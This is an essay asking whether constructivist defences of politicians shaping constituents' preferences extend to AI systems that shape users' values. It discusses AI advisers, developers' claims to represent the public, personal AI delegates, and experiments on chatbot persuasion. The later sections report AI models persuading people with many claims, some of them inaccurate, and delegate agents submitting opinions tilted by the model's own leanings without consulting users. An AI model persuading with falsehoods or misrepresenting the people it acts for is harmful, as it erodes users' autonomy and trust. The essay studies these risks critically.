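# Elected Representatives and AI Systems That Shape Users' Values: Where the Analogy Fails

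## Why some theorists accept representatives who shape their constituents' preferences

Political representatives speak, decide or act in public life on behalf of others. Members of parliament do this for their districts, and trade unions, charities and campaigners do it less formally. On the usual view, citizens already have wishes and interests, and representatives convey these to government. Over the past two decades, a number of political theorists have argued that representation also partly forms the interests and identities of the people represented. This is the constructivist theory of representation. Many who hold it think that it is not inherently undemocratic for a politician to change what her voters want, and that she may do so legitimately under certain conditions.

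AI systems that talk with people can also change what those people want and value. A developer, the company that trains such a system and sets its rules of conduct, might therefore use the constructivist defence to argue that if a senator may alter her constituents' priorities, a chatbot may alter its users'. The defence relies on many assumptions about the senator's situation, and whether it also applies to a chatbot depends on those assumptions.

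### The older picture and its trouble

The standard account of representation comes from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). For Pitkin, to represent something absent is to make it present again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she thought people use the word in four ways. A representative may hold a position under formal rules, resemble the people she represents, stand for them as a symbol, or advance their interests through her actions. The formal rules cover authorization, the act by which people give someone the right to speak or act for them, and accountability, the duty to answer for one's conduct to people who can impose a penalty or remove one from the role. An election provides both, since voters put a politician into office and can later vote her out.

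All of this assumes, as Pitkin wrote, that the represented must be "somehow logically prior" and that the representative must respond to them, "rather than the other way around". Samuel Hayat (2019), in *Representation as Proposition*, calls such views representation as composition. In these views, a people already exists, a procedure such as voting or drawing lots selects a smaller body from it, and that body is legitimate because it consists of something the people already had, whether votes, opinions or social characteristics.

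This picture is attractive because it supplies a standard for judging representatives, which is how closely their votes match what their constituents want. *Political Representation as Communicative Practice* (Wolkenstein and Wratil, 2025) describes a large quantitative literature that takes roughly this approach. Researchers survey the residents of a district or country and check whether parties' positions or government policies match the answers.

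Voters' survey answers depend partly on the politicians. Lisa Disch's *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox* cites research on how citizens learn, which found that political groups form and define their interests in response to proposals from representatives. Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argued in 2000 that American politicians used opinion polls mainly to find wording that would sway the public, and much less to learn what the public wanted. If a senator persuades her voters to support a tariff and then votes for it, a later survey will show a perfect match between their views and her vote. As Thomas Fossen notes in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, if politicians shape their voters' preferences, those preferences cannot serve as an independent benchmark for judging the politicians. Worse, the most effective persuader will score best if politicians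 are judged by the gap between their votes and their voters' preferences.

Researchers expect representatives to follow citizens' preferences, but they find that those preferences vary with context. One could conclude that citizens are too suggestible for democracy to be healthy, a problem that Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, calls the dilemma of democratic competence. She blames the expectation that representatives follow preferences, rather than the citizens.

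### Making a claim, mobilizing a public

Michael Saward (2016), in *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, argues that representatives make claims rather than simply transmit preferences their constituents already have. A representative claim is a claim to represent someone or something, or to know what represents their interests. It has a maker, a would-be representative, a picture of the people concerned and an audience. The people concerned are the claim's constituency, and it is their acceptance or rejection that counts. Representation then exists because somebody performs it and the right constituency accepts it, and it lasts only as long as both continue to do so.

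A claim of this sort is always selective. A party that says it speaks for the elderly portrays several million people of different incomes, health and opinions as a group with shared interests, though many of them may never have thought of themselves that way. Fossen uses the example of a king to explain how a portrait can change its sitter. A self-conscious king sees a painting of himself as a majestic figure, gains confidence, adjusts his posture and becomes majestic. He was not majestic already, and the painting alone did not make him so, because he had to take up the image it offered. Constituencies change in the same way. Someone describes them, they recognise themselves in the description or refuse to, and their conduct follows. For constructivists, this response is what distinguishes leading people from merely acting on them.

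They do not all give that step the same weight. Wolkenstein and Wratil distinguish two constructivist traditions. In the radical-democratic one, especially in Ernesto Laclau's late work on populism, a leader constructs a people more or less from the top down, and the people's part is chiefly to love the leader. In the interactive tradition, where they place Saward, the audience can always answer back. Saward's imagined constituent asks, "who are you to tell me who I am and what I need?" Only the interactive version can be used to defend shaping other people's preferences, because Laclau's version may accurately describe how leaders make publics, but it gives constituents no standing to complain.

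On Saward's account, representation arises from claims and their acceptance, so a representative need not hold elected office. Any analogy with AI depends on this point. Oxfam and Greenpeace, for example, make representative claims. They can take up grievances that parties neglect, react to events between elections and speak for people on both sides of a border. Saward thinks such unelected claimants can be democratically valuable, but adds that some are far from benign.

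Disch makes a positive case for shaping preferences in a Democracy Paradox podcast interview, *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership*, where she describes representation as mobilization. Only a fraction of the public knows enough about the feasible policy options to instruct a representative. Campaigns give everyone else slogans, which are nearly useless as policy guidance but very good for showing people what the fight is about and drawing them into it. She remarks that nobody in the 1970s woke up wanting to pay more for unleaded gasoline; advocates thought of it for them. People also want control over what representatives do in their name, which a mere messenger could give them. But this conflicts with their desire for representatives creative enough to show them something they had not imagined.

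Disch's strongest argument is that if representatives could respond only to demands that had already formed, the people who were already organised would benefit. Large numbers of people seldom organise themselves, and Disch says the wealthiest do so most readily, when they feel that their property is under threat. She is therefore willing to tolerate much that an idealist would call manipulation, but not staged pretence. Her example is the British and American leaders who, on the account she follows, had already agreed to invade Iraq and then put on a search for weapons as though its result would decide the matter. This limit is defensible, but it rules out only deception, so it would still allow a sincere speaker to press a view relentlessly on constituents who hear no one else.

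In her book *Making Constituencies*, Disch takes from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider the idea of bias, the power to exploit some kinds of conflict and suppress others. Every act of representation draws attention to some divisions and away from others. A campaign about immigration, for example, also draws attention away from rents. On this view, asking whether voters' opinions are really their own gets nowhere, because nobody can isolate the part that is. To judge a representative's influence, one can instead observe which conflicts it provokes and which it suppresses. Those observations don't settle whether the influence is acceptable, and more conflict is not always better. Disch blames the bitterness of American polarization on the deliberate mobilizing of constituencies against each other.

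### When acceptance counts as democratic support

Saward's legitimacy conditions are the circumstances under which a constituency's acceptance of a claim counts as democratic support for it. He gives acceptance the main role because democracy means that the people concerned decide, so no outside standard of what makes a good representative can overrule them. Their acceptance has to be ongoing, so one agreement can't be treated as permanent. On this view, a claim can be both democratically legitimate and morally bad, and Saward says outright that his criteria are only for democratic legitimacy.

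However, acceptance counts only if people are free to withhold it. Saward draws on A. John Simmons's work on consent to argue that people must accept intentionally and voluntarily, without threats of violence or undue burdens, though he concedes that no choice is wholly unconstrained. If acceptance must be intentional, someone who drifts into a new opinion without noticing that anybody has put a claim to him has not accepted anything.

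The remaining conditions concern the setting in which people decide. People should have many places, times and opportunities to make and hear claims, so that a voter who hears a claim at a rally can hear the case against it elsewhere. They also need equal access to claim-making, free of coercion. Saward means access to the resources that come with a position in society, and he is not optimistic about equality here, because differences in education alone produce differences in confidence, articulacy and access to the media. Claims should also vary in kind, both in what they are based on and in who makes them. A large number of claims does not guarantee this variety, since ten parties with the same pitch give voters hardly any choice.

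Reflexivity is the degree to which a system of representation invites objections to its claims and responds to them. Saward takes the idea from Disch, for whom it is the measure of a whole political system's legitimacy. A system can invite objections without responding to them, as when a government runs a complaints office but ignores the complaints. It can also respond without inviting objections. A government that quietly adjusts its message whenever the polls dip is responding in a way, but it hasn't given anyone the chance to object.

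Last, no group should be completely excluded from both formal and informal politics. People whom a community does not recognise as members cannot meaningfully accept or reject what others say on their behalf, even if debate among everyone else is lively.

Saward insists that this is a matter of degree, and he suggests placing claims on a matrix according to how much acceptance they receive and how open the conditions are. Low acceptance is informative when conditions are open, because people had every chance to accept the claim. High acceptance in closed conditions may also be informative, but nobody can be sure what it indicates. The scheme is hard to apply because he sets no threshold and assigns no weights, though leaving them out is probably honest.

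He says democratic legitimacy is less likely where one source or type of claim dominates, where marginal interests have few openings to make new claims, and where there is little opportunity to contest the claims that circulate. These conditions describe the system rather than the conduct of individual speakers, so even a truthful, well-meaning speaker who crowds out others makes the acceptance she wins less legitimate.

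When people cast equal votes in a more or less fair election, the winner can credibly say that the constituency accepted her. An unelected claimant has no such result to cite, so Saward concludes that the surrounding conditions matter even more in her case. Where those conditions are missing altogether, he allows that a democrat may, as a second best, provisionally favour people who are working to create them, such as dissidents under a dictatorship, even though nobody can tell how much support they have.

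### Imposing an identity and proposing one

Theorists disagree about how much constituents' acceptance proves when the person claiming to represent them helped to produce it. Wolkenstein and Wratil would give citizens the main say in evaluating their representatives, because they see citizens' approval as the basis of legitimacy. Hayat is more suspicious, citing Pitkin's warning that if representation exists whenever people feel satisfied with their leaders, then representing becomes the business of making them feel satisfied. At the extreme, this leads to what Pitkin called the fascist theory of representation. When a constituency accepts a claim that partly created it, it is certainly represented, but its acceptance alone doesn't show whether the representation is democratic. The acceptance might express the constituents' own judgement or only the power of the person making the claim.

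Hayat therefore distinguishes two ways in which representation can create a political subject. In representation as imposition, people receive an identity from their representative and adhere to it. Hobbes saw the sovereign this way, since he thought a multitude becomes one person only when one person represents it, and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu saw working-class parties in much the same way. In representation as proposition, people still get the identity from someone else's claim, but they also gain the ability to judge, criticise and reject it.

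His example is the Luxembourg Commission, an official body that the provisional government set up after the revolution of 1848 to represent the workers of Paris. The government hoped that workers who were discussing reforms indoors would not demonstrate in the streets. It was implicitly claiming that the workers were a class that deliberated peacefully. Their delegates accepted that they were a class, but at the first session they refused to sit until the government met their demands, and so obtained the first social legislation in modern France. They went on to settle workplace disputes as a kind of labour court and to promote workers' associations. The government had helped shape the workers into a political group, and the group then pursued aims the government had not intended.

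Hayat argues that the workers could reject the official picture of them because any description of a group is simpler than the group. The delegates had guild traditions, older plans for associations and their own experience of work, all of which the official picture left out, and they used these to put together another picture. This explanation is open to a constructivist because it doesn't assume that the workers had a true identity all along. People can test a claim when they have material from elsewhere to test it with. This is the most useful point in his account for judging other kinds of influence, because it treats the capacity to reject a proposal as something that depends on what else a person has seen, heard and done, rather than as a formal permission.

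Hayat concludes that undisputed agreement between representatives and constituents should arouse suspicion, and that representation is more democratic the more it prompts people to test the claims made about them. He calls this standard inclusiveness. Taken strictly, it seems too demanding. People sometimes accept a claim readily because it is right, and it would be odd to require them to resist it first. Hayat allows for this when he says that people can accept a claim after testing it, but he wants evidence that they tested it.

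### Can a constructivist tell good shaping from bad?

Critics object that if representation entirely forms people's political preferences, nobody can say that a politician betrayed her constituents' interests, because they had none apart from the ones she and her rivals gave them. Nor can anyone say that one way of mobilizing people serves them better than another. Giuseppe Ballacci, in *Constructivist Representation and Democracy*, describes a normative deadlock and observes that constructivism ends up confirming what the elitist school always said, that one cannot understand what constituents prefer independently of elites' strategic manoeuvres. Disch plainly thinks that some ways of dividing the public are bad for democracy, but according to this objection, her own theory gives her no grounds for thinking so.

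Constructivists mostly reply by judging the conditions under which people formed their preferences, rather than the preferences themselves. They ask whether rival claims were available, whether objections were heard, and whether anyone could say no. Saward's conditions, Disch's reflexivity and Hayat's inclusiveness are all versions of this reply. It answers a good part of the objection, because these conditions can be judged without knowing what people would have wanted if nobody had influenced them. For example, one can tell a one-party state from an open society without that knowledge.

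This does not fully answer the objection, because it does not explain why open contestation should be what matters. If representation shapes every value, it also shapes people's attachment to contestation, and a regime that taught its subjects to dislike argument could claim their sincere agreement that argument is overrated. Somebody has to hold the conditions fixed from outside the process. Fossen argues that because Disch denies that the represented have any priority, she cannot explain why a system that stirs up objections is more representative than one that instils acquiescence.

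His own repair seems the best available. He reads Pitkin's dictum as a statement about justification, which leaves representatives free to influence their constituents. A representative owes her constituents reasons for her actions in terms of their interests, but they owe her no reasons in terms of hers. She may help to form those interests, but nobody, including her, has the final say on what they are. Because her reading of their interests is fallible, she has to stay open to correction by her constituents. If she insulates herself from their objections, she has stopped representing them and is acting on her own conceited view of them. On this reading, the legitimacy conditions rest on more than democrats' preferences, because they are what allows people to correct an influential person's judgement about their interests.

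So the objection defeats a thoroughgoing constructivism but not a moderate one, on which people bring to the encounter at least a capacity for judgement and some experience that the speaker did not provide. Because of this concession, anyone who applies the theory elsewhere cannot justify influence by constructivism alone. Constructivism removes only the complaint that influence disturbs preferences which ought to have been left alone, and the rest of the justification has to come from the conditions.

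### The argument for AI systems

With those pieces in place, the case for AI systems that shape their users' values runs as follows.

1. People do not carry around a finished set of values that outside influence could simply leave alone. Those who speak to them and for them partly form what they want.
2. So the bare fact that a speaker shapes people's values does not make the shaping illegitimate.
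3. When politicians shape their constituents' preferences, they do so legitimately to the degree that the legitimacy conditions hold.
4. The conditions are the source of that legitimacy, and the office of politician is not. Anyone who shapes values under equivalent conditions has an equivalent defence.
5. AI systems shape the values of their users.
6. The legitimacy conditions hold for AI systems about as well as they hold for politicians, or design and institutions could make them hold.
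7. Therefore AI systems that shape their users' values do so legitimately, or could, to about the same degree as politicians.

The first three premises are moderate constructivism, and a reader who still thinks that citizens' wishes come first and representatives should follow them will reject them. The fourth generalises Saward's treatment of unelected representatives, and a theorist such as Nadia Urbinati, who ties democratic legitimacy to electoral procedure, will reject it. It also tacitly extends Saward's conditions from political claims to all of a person's values, including those about how to raise children and what to do about an ageing parent. People don't expect a friend to have democratic legitimacy before taking advice on such things. A defender of AI systems could therefore argue that the standard is too strict for them, but she would be giving up the analogy with representatives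 and would need another argument. The fifth premise is empirical, and most of the dispute will be about the sixth.

Listing differences between politicians and AI systems does not by itself refute the analogy. A difference counts as a disanalogy here when it may prevent an argument about one from holding for the other. The fourth premise helps identify such differences. Because legitimacy comes from the conditions, a difference breaks the analogy only if it removes one of those conditions and nothing else supplies it.

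Oxfam is a useful test case. Nobody votes for it, so its constituency lacks the clearest means of accepting or rejecting a claim. On Saward's view, there may be other means, since Oxfam's claims are public, other organisations dispute them, and people can disown them. If these let the constituency refuse a claim, they can substitute for the missing vote, and its absence does not break the analogy between Oxfam and a senator. The analogy does break if the poor people for whom Oxfam speaks have no practical way to object.

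Even if a missing condition has no substitute now, a feasible design or institution might restore it. If one would, the analogy fails for the AI systems people now use but might hold for better ones. If none would, the argument fails outright. Rival voices may also compensate for the lack of a vote, or a vote for a shortage of rival voices, but neither can do so when both are missing, so two differences that look harmless separately may together defeat the argument.

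## Who the representative would be when an AI system shapes values

The legitimacy conditions apply only when someone has made a representative claim. An AI system can change a person's values even if nobody has claimed to represent her. The analogy with politicians therefore holds only if someone makes that claim.

### The parts of a claim

*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) divides a claim to represent people into five parts. A maker presents a subject, the would-be representative, to an audience. The subject stands for an object, which is a picture of the people concerned, while the people themselves are the referent. When a member of parliament says that she embodies her constituency's interests, she is both maker and subject. The object is the constituency as she describes it. The referent is the residents, including everything about them that her description leaves out. The residents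 are also the audience, who must decide whether to believe her.

A representative's picture of the people (the object) can differ from the people themselves (the referent). In the 2005 British general election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the British as deeply worried about immigration. Much of the electorate did not recognise itself in this portrayal, and the vote largely failed to support it.

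The maker and the subject can also be different people. Saward imagines telling western politicians that the singer Bono symbolises the needs of debt-ridden societies. Here Saward is the maker, Bono is the subject, and the politicians are the audience, so they could accept the claim without anyone in the indebted countries having heard of it.

The maker of a claim wants audience members to see themselves as the group in question, accept the claim's description of them, and accept the subject as speaking and acting for them. They can refuse any of these and turn the claim back on its maker, which Saward calls reading back. He even says that a claim hardly exists unless an audience acknowledges it and can accept or reject it.

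The table sets the member of parliament beside three things people might have in mind when they say that an AI system shapes values.

| | Member of parliament | Assistant that advises a user | Developer that says its model reflects the public's values | Personal delegate that votes or negotiates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The member | The assistant, under its developer's rules | The developer | The user who appoints it, or the company that sells it |
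| Subject | The member | None | The model | The delegate |
| Object | The constituency as she describes it | The user as the advice describes her | The public's values as the developer measured them | The user's preferences as her profile records them |
| Referent | The residents | The user | The public | The user |
| Audience | The residents | The user | Customers, regulators and the public | Officials, other delegates or the other party to a deal |

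### An assistant that speaks for nobody

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home. It asks what matters to her, sets out the options and suggests that she has given too little weight to her own health. After several such conversations, she cares more about her independence than before. The chatbot has helped to change her values, but it has not offered to represent her to her father, the care home or anyone else.

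A user can accept or reject an AI assistant's advice, but there is no claim to represent her. Her agreement may show that the advice was good or that she was tired of arguing, but it can't show support for a representative, because she doesn't have one. The constructivist defence therefore doesn't apply. This doesn't make the influence wrong, but anyone defending it would have to appeal to what makes advice acceptable, such as honesty and respect for the other person's judgement.

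This exposes a gap in the fourth premise of the argument for AI systems, that anyone who shapes values under equivalent conditions has an equivalent defence. It is reasonable to extend the defence from senators to Oxfam because Oxfam also claims to speak for people, but nothing in Saward's account supports extending it to influence that involves no such claim.

As with Hayat's Paris workers, we can still apply a weaker test by asking whether the woman heard other views and had a real chance to disagree. If she did, she was able to resist the influence, which matters even though it falls short of democratic support.

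A constructivist might reply that the assistant does make a claim, though an implicit one. Saward thinks the member of parliament's claim is also largely implicit, because everyone is used to her institution, and that people mostly spell out a claim when it is new or controversial. His definition also covers claims to *know* what represents someone's interests. The assistant seems to claim such knowledge if it tells the woman that she really wants permission to stop.

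Fossen's distinction between two kinds of representation answers this reply. When a lawyer represents her client, the relation has two terms (x represents y) and gives her the role of acting for him. When she represents him as an innocent bystander in her closing statement, the relation has three terms (x represents y as z) and describes him, which anybody can do. Fossen objects that Saward's definition conflates the two. Someone can say what a group's interests are without claiming to be its representative, and can claim the role without yet saying what the interests are.

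The assistant represents the woman *as* someone who wants permission to stop, but it does not act as her representative, so she has fewer grounds for objecting. Fossen imagines a spokesman for retirees who says that he speaks for the elderly, that they deserve their pensions, and that the government should drop its plan to raise the retirement age. An opponent can dispute his right to speak for them, his description of them or his policy. The woman can dispute the assistant's description of her and the advice that follows from it, but it would be odd for her to dispute its right to speak for her, because it has not spoken to anyone on her behalf.

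So the reply fails for an assistant that only advises, though it does draw attention to how the influence works. The king in Fossen's example grew into his portrait, and a user may grow into an assistant's description of her in the same way. Constructivism describes this process rather well but doesn't justify it, because the duties that would make the influence acceptable, such as staying open to correction, come with the role of representative. Perhaps advisers should have similar duties, but that needs a separate argument.

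The reply would succeed if the assistant offered to settle the matter for her, or wrote to the care home in her name. Many AI systems can now do these things, and an assistant may go from describing a user to acting for her in a single conversation. Once it acts for her, it is her delegate, at least for that task.

### A developer that says its model reflects the public

A developer that announces that its model reflects the public's values makes a representative claim, or something close to one. It puts the model forward much as Saward put forward Bono. The statement might only describe a resemblance between the model's answers and the public's answers in a survey. It becomes a claim to represent when the developer uses it to justify letting the model take sides on contested questions, because the model is then supposed to stand in for the public's judgement.

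Developers have some basis for such a claim. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, mention collective constitutional AI, a method of training a model on the values of a chosen population. They also cite research finding that leading models reflect a rather narrow set of human values. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, note that large technology companies funded many projects that use language models for democratic purposes. Some people, they add, might therefore dismiss the projects as "democracy-washing". They set motives aside and judge the projects by what they could achieve, which seems fair, since a self-interested company can still consult people properly.

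A harder problem is that the public may not have a single set of values to represent. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that the collective will is indeterminate, and illustrates part of the difficulty with seven voters and three options. Four voters rank the options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. If the option with the most first places wins, a wins with four. If each voter instead gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last, b wins with 9 points to a's 8 and c's 4. Both rules are defensible, and the voters' rankings are the same under each. A developer that asks the public what its model should value has to choose a rule, the questions and the people to ask, and these choices partly determine the result.

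On a constructivist view this is not a problem in itself, because every representative partly creates her own picture of her constituents. But it means the developer is making a claim that people may dispute rather than reporting a measurement. The wrong people may also be the ones who accept it, since a regulator may be satisfied, or a customer may subscribe because the model writes good code, without the public accepting the claim.

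Even real public acceptance of a model's values would leave part of the question open. Suppose most people endorsed those values, including a permissive view of assisted dying, and the model gradually changed the mind of a user who opposed it. The majority's approval of her new view would not mean that she had agreed to have her mind changed. The developer's claim is about the model's values, but the original worry was about the model's effect on its users.

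Revel and Pénigaud propose a more modest way for AI to show the public a picture of itself, which they call an AI reflector. People first write privately about an issue in their own words, while a language model prompts them to think further and may offer testimony, counterarguments or facts that contradict them. A language model then combines everyone's considered answers into an account of where people agree and where their views cannot be reconciled. Citizens should recognise themselves in the result (the mirror criterion), and each person should first have weighed her view against other values (the reflective criterion). Revel and Pénigaud think opinion polls meet only the mirror criterion.

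They insist that the output should be a compass that shows possible directions without binding anyone, so citizens and institutions still have to choose. If one picture could pass for a perfect expression of what the people want, its owners could silence opponents in the name of a will the opponents supposedly share. In Fossen's terms, a reflector represents the public as divided in a particular way but does not act for it. Its use therefore involves no claim to rule, and if people can see the picture and dispute it, the reflector comes closer to Hayat's representation as proposition than most other uses of AI.

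Revel and Pénigaud also hope that reflectors would offer non-partisan political representation. A reflector can be non-partisan in that no party controls its summary, but the summary can hardly be neutral, since it includes some divisions and leaves out others. Their comparison of methods lists reflectors as not interpretable, so a citizen who thinks the summary has left her out could not trace how that happened. The model that prompts people to think further might also influence them before they write anything. Revel and Pénigaud worry about this, and about people relying too heavily on the model as they form their opinions. Several competing reflectors, run by different bodies, would be safer than one.

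### A delegate for each citizen

The relation between lawyer and client has two roles, and a user and her personal delegate fit them easily. The user appoints software to act for her, and the software deals with other people, or with their software, in her name.

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) goes furthest, proposing that every citizen have an AI agent trained to reflect her political views and ethical intuitions, and that these agents vote on every piece of legislation. Each citizen would decide how much freedom to give her agent and when to step in. Lavi compares the agent to a hired lawyer and doesn't want it to be a digital clone. The scheme would bring back direct democracy without requiring anyone to read all the bills. Lavi's greatest worry is that it needs leaders who would set it up and then give up power.

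AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, starts with a more limited role for AI, as an assistant that advises on candidates, donations and ballot initiatives. Later, AI proxies might vote on their owners' behalf, consulting them when unsure, and ballots could then include hundreds of items. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly suggests that AI agents that know their users' preferences could take part in public deliberation for them and reduce people's reliance on elected lawmakers.

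Whether software can know a citizen's preferences well enough is partly an empirical question. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studies digital twins, which are models of a person's political preferences built from what she has already said. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies from a list of 67 that researchers had drawn from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the others more accurately than a rule which assumed that left-wing volunteers always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing volunteers Bolsonaro's. That is a low standard for something that would cast votes, though party-line politicians have to meet roughly the same one. Gudiño-Rosero also built twins of Swiss political parties from their lawmakers' records, and observes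 that one can check a personal twin against the person, whereas a collective twin has to combine many viewpoints without losing the differences between them. A developer that says its model reflects the public has this problem on a much larger scale.

Lazar and Manuali are willing to suppose that delegates predict well. They also grant that elected politicians often represent people badly and that the experiment is worth running. They object that delegation loses something democracy is for, the chance for people to change their political preferences by dealing with each other. Their first complaint is that existing projects treat preferences as static, extrapolating from an initial survey without letting people update their positions. Designers could fix this by having the delegate keep going back to its owner. Their deeper complaint is that the owner never meets the people who disagree with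 her, so she doesn't come to see the matter from their point of view or adjust her position through an exchange that she can connect with them. Lazar and Manuali think such exchanges yield better-considered preferences, help opponents live together, and are valuable in their own right.

Having AI agents represent citizens raises other doubts. People who lose a majority vote can see why they lost, but would have less reason to accept the output of an opaque system. Citizens do not develop civic virtue by handing politics to software. A population of agents may also lack the variety of knowledge and outlook that helps democracies make good decisions.

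An experiment by Anthis and colleagues bears on the complaint about static preferences. They had 746 Americans divide a budget among four AI safety priorities before and after three processes. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took her place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed her and wrote the policy. People who took part directly changed their allocations by 15.4 percentage points on average, while those represented by an agent changed theirs by 13.9 points. The difference was statistically significant but small, so people evidently still change their views when they delegate.

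This does not answer the deeper complaint. Even in the direct discussion, the other speakers were AI agents, so no participant met another human in any of the three processes. Every participant also went through all three, so there was no control group that only answered the budget question twice, and some of the change in their answers may be ordinary inconsistency. If the processes caused the rest, AI systems caused it, through the interview or the discussion. Delegates may shape their owners' preferences quite a lot, although their advocates did not want them for that purpose.

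*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied AI delegates on a public platform of the same name, which the researchers built. Each agent interviews its user, keeps a written profile of her, and joins deliberations without asking her first when it judges that it has enough information. She can edit or withdraw anything it has said on her behalf. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform's own software, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been content with what their agents submitted, but it is at least as likely that most of them never looked at it.

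Opinions that agents wrote unprompted were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. Within the same deliberation, their similarity averaged 0.745, against 0.649 for the interview-based opinions, where 1 means identical. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase. Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. There were only 33 interview-based opinions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the underlying model's leanings filled gaps in the agents' information about their users. Low and colleagues leave open whether delegated deliberation can change the people it represents. When a user edited an opinion, their platform could not show whether she was correcting her agent or had changed her mind.

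Giving each person one AI delegate would not make people equal either. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, Anthis and colleagues found that a person got a result closer to her wishes if she told her delegate to write longer messages or be less cooperative. The result also depended on which company's model the delegate ran on.

The constructivist defence applies best in this case, because there is a real representative whom the user has authorized, and she can correct or dismiss it more easily than a voter can remove a senator. Yet the people who propose delegates seldom want this defence. They hold the older view that citizens' preferences come first, so to them a delegate that changes its user's mind is malfunctioning. If constructivists are right, the delegate will change her mind anyway, because its profile depicts her in a particular way and she may come to believe that depiction. AI Frontiers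 warns that people who believe the AI's version of their preferences could lose any sense of personal conviction.

Lazar and Manuali's objection should also trouble constructivists more than most people. If interests form partly through political conflict, and the delegates do the arguing, owners receive the results of arguments in which only their profiles were challenged. A delegate would do better to bring its owner the strongest objections from the other side and sometimes send her to hear them in person, though this would save her less time.

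The differences between politicians and AI systems do not affect these cases equally. The absence of elections matters most for a developer that claims to speak for the public, because a delegate's owner can already dismiss it and an advising assistant holds no office. The lack of a rival speaker and the private tailoring of influence mainly concern the assistant, as do experiments on how far conversations change people's minds. Those experiments bear on whether users could resist the assistant's influence, since it makes no claim to represent them that the results could support. The reach of a single model also concerns the assistant, as well as delegates if millions of them run on the same model. The developer's control over the model bears directly on its own claim to reflect the public, but it affects the other two cases too, because whoever can change the model can change the advice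 people receive and how their delegates act.

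## How far conversations with AI systems move views and values

The fifth premise of the argument for AI systems is that they shape their users' values. Researchers usually test claims of this kind by asking people for an opinion, having them talk with a chatbot for a few minutes, and asking again. The answers do change, but they can change for reasons that don't involve values.

Suppose a voter opposes a carbon tax because she thinks it would hurt poor households. If she learns that they would get most of the money back, her factual belief changes. If she then supports the tax, her policy attitude changes too, though she may care about poor households exactly as much as before. Her values change only if she comes to care less about those households or more about the climate. That should also affect her views on other questions, such as fuel duty or flood defences. Researchers who ask only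 about the tax cannot tell whether her values changed.

### Chatbots told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after messaging one of 19 language models for about nine minutes. The models had instructions to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. On average, participants' opinions moved 9.4 points further than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

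The experiments varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes the models persuasive. The table gives the extra shift from each change. Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |
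| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 |
| A later version of GPT-4o that differs only in post-training | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the reply it predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence, instead of a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Personalization | 0.43 |

Personalization never added more than a point. It meant giving the model the user's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, politics and other details. The estimate for model size pools all the models, but among those post-trained by their developers, larger models were not reliably more persuasive. Using a second model to choose replies made a small open model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a persuader doesn't need the resources of a large company.

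Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than any other approach in these experiments, although *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the benefit of this instruction depends strongly on the model. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. This suggests that the conversations mostly changed what people believed about the issues, and their attitudes followed. A large change in attitude evidently doesn't require a change in values, though this doesn't prove that people's values stayed the same.

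Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, with nearly a third of its claims inaccurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, by 8.3. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did,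 even though the debaters had chosen the issues, been paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters improved slightly, to 9.7 points, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers matched its messages to the debaters' in length and timing, at about 50 words sent after about a minute and a half. This limit reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

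The number of claims a persuader made predicted how far people moved better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Hayat's Paris workers could test the government's picture of them against their own experience of work, but few people have comparable experience of tax policy, and a long message that arrives within a second leaves little time to look anything up.

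In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. The AI increased donations by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by about 7 pence.

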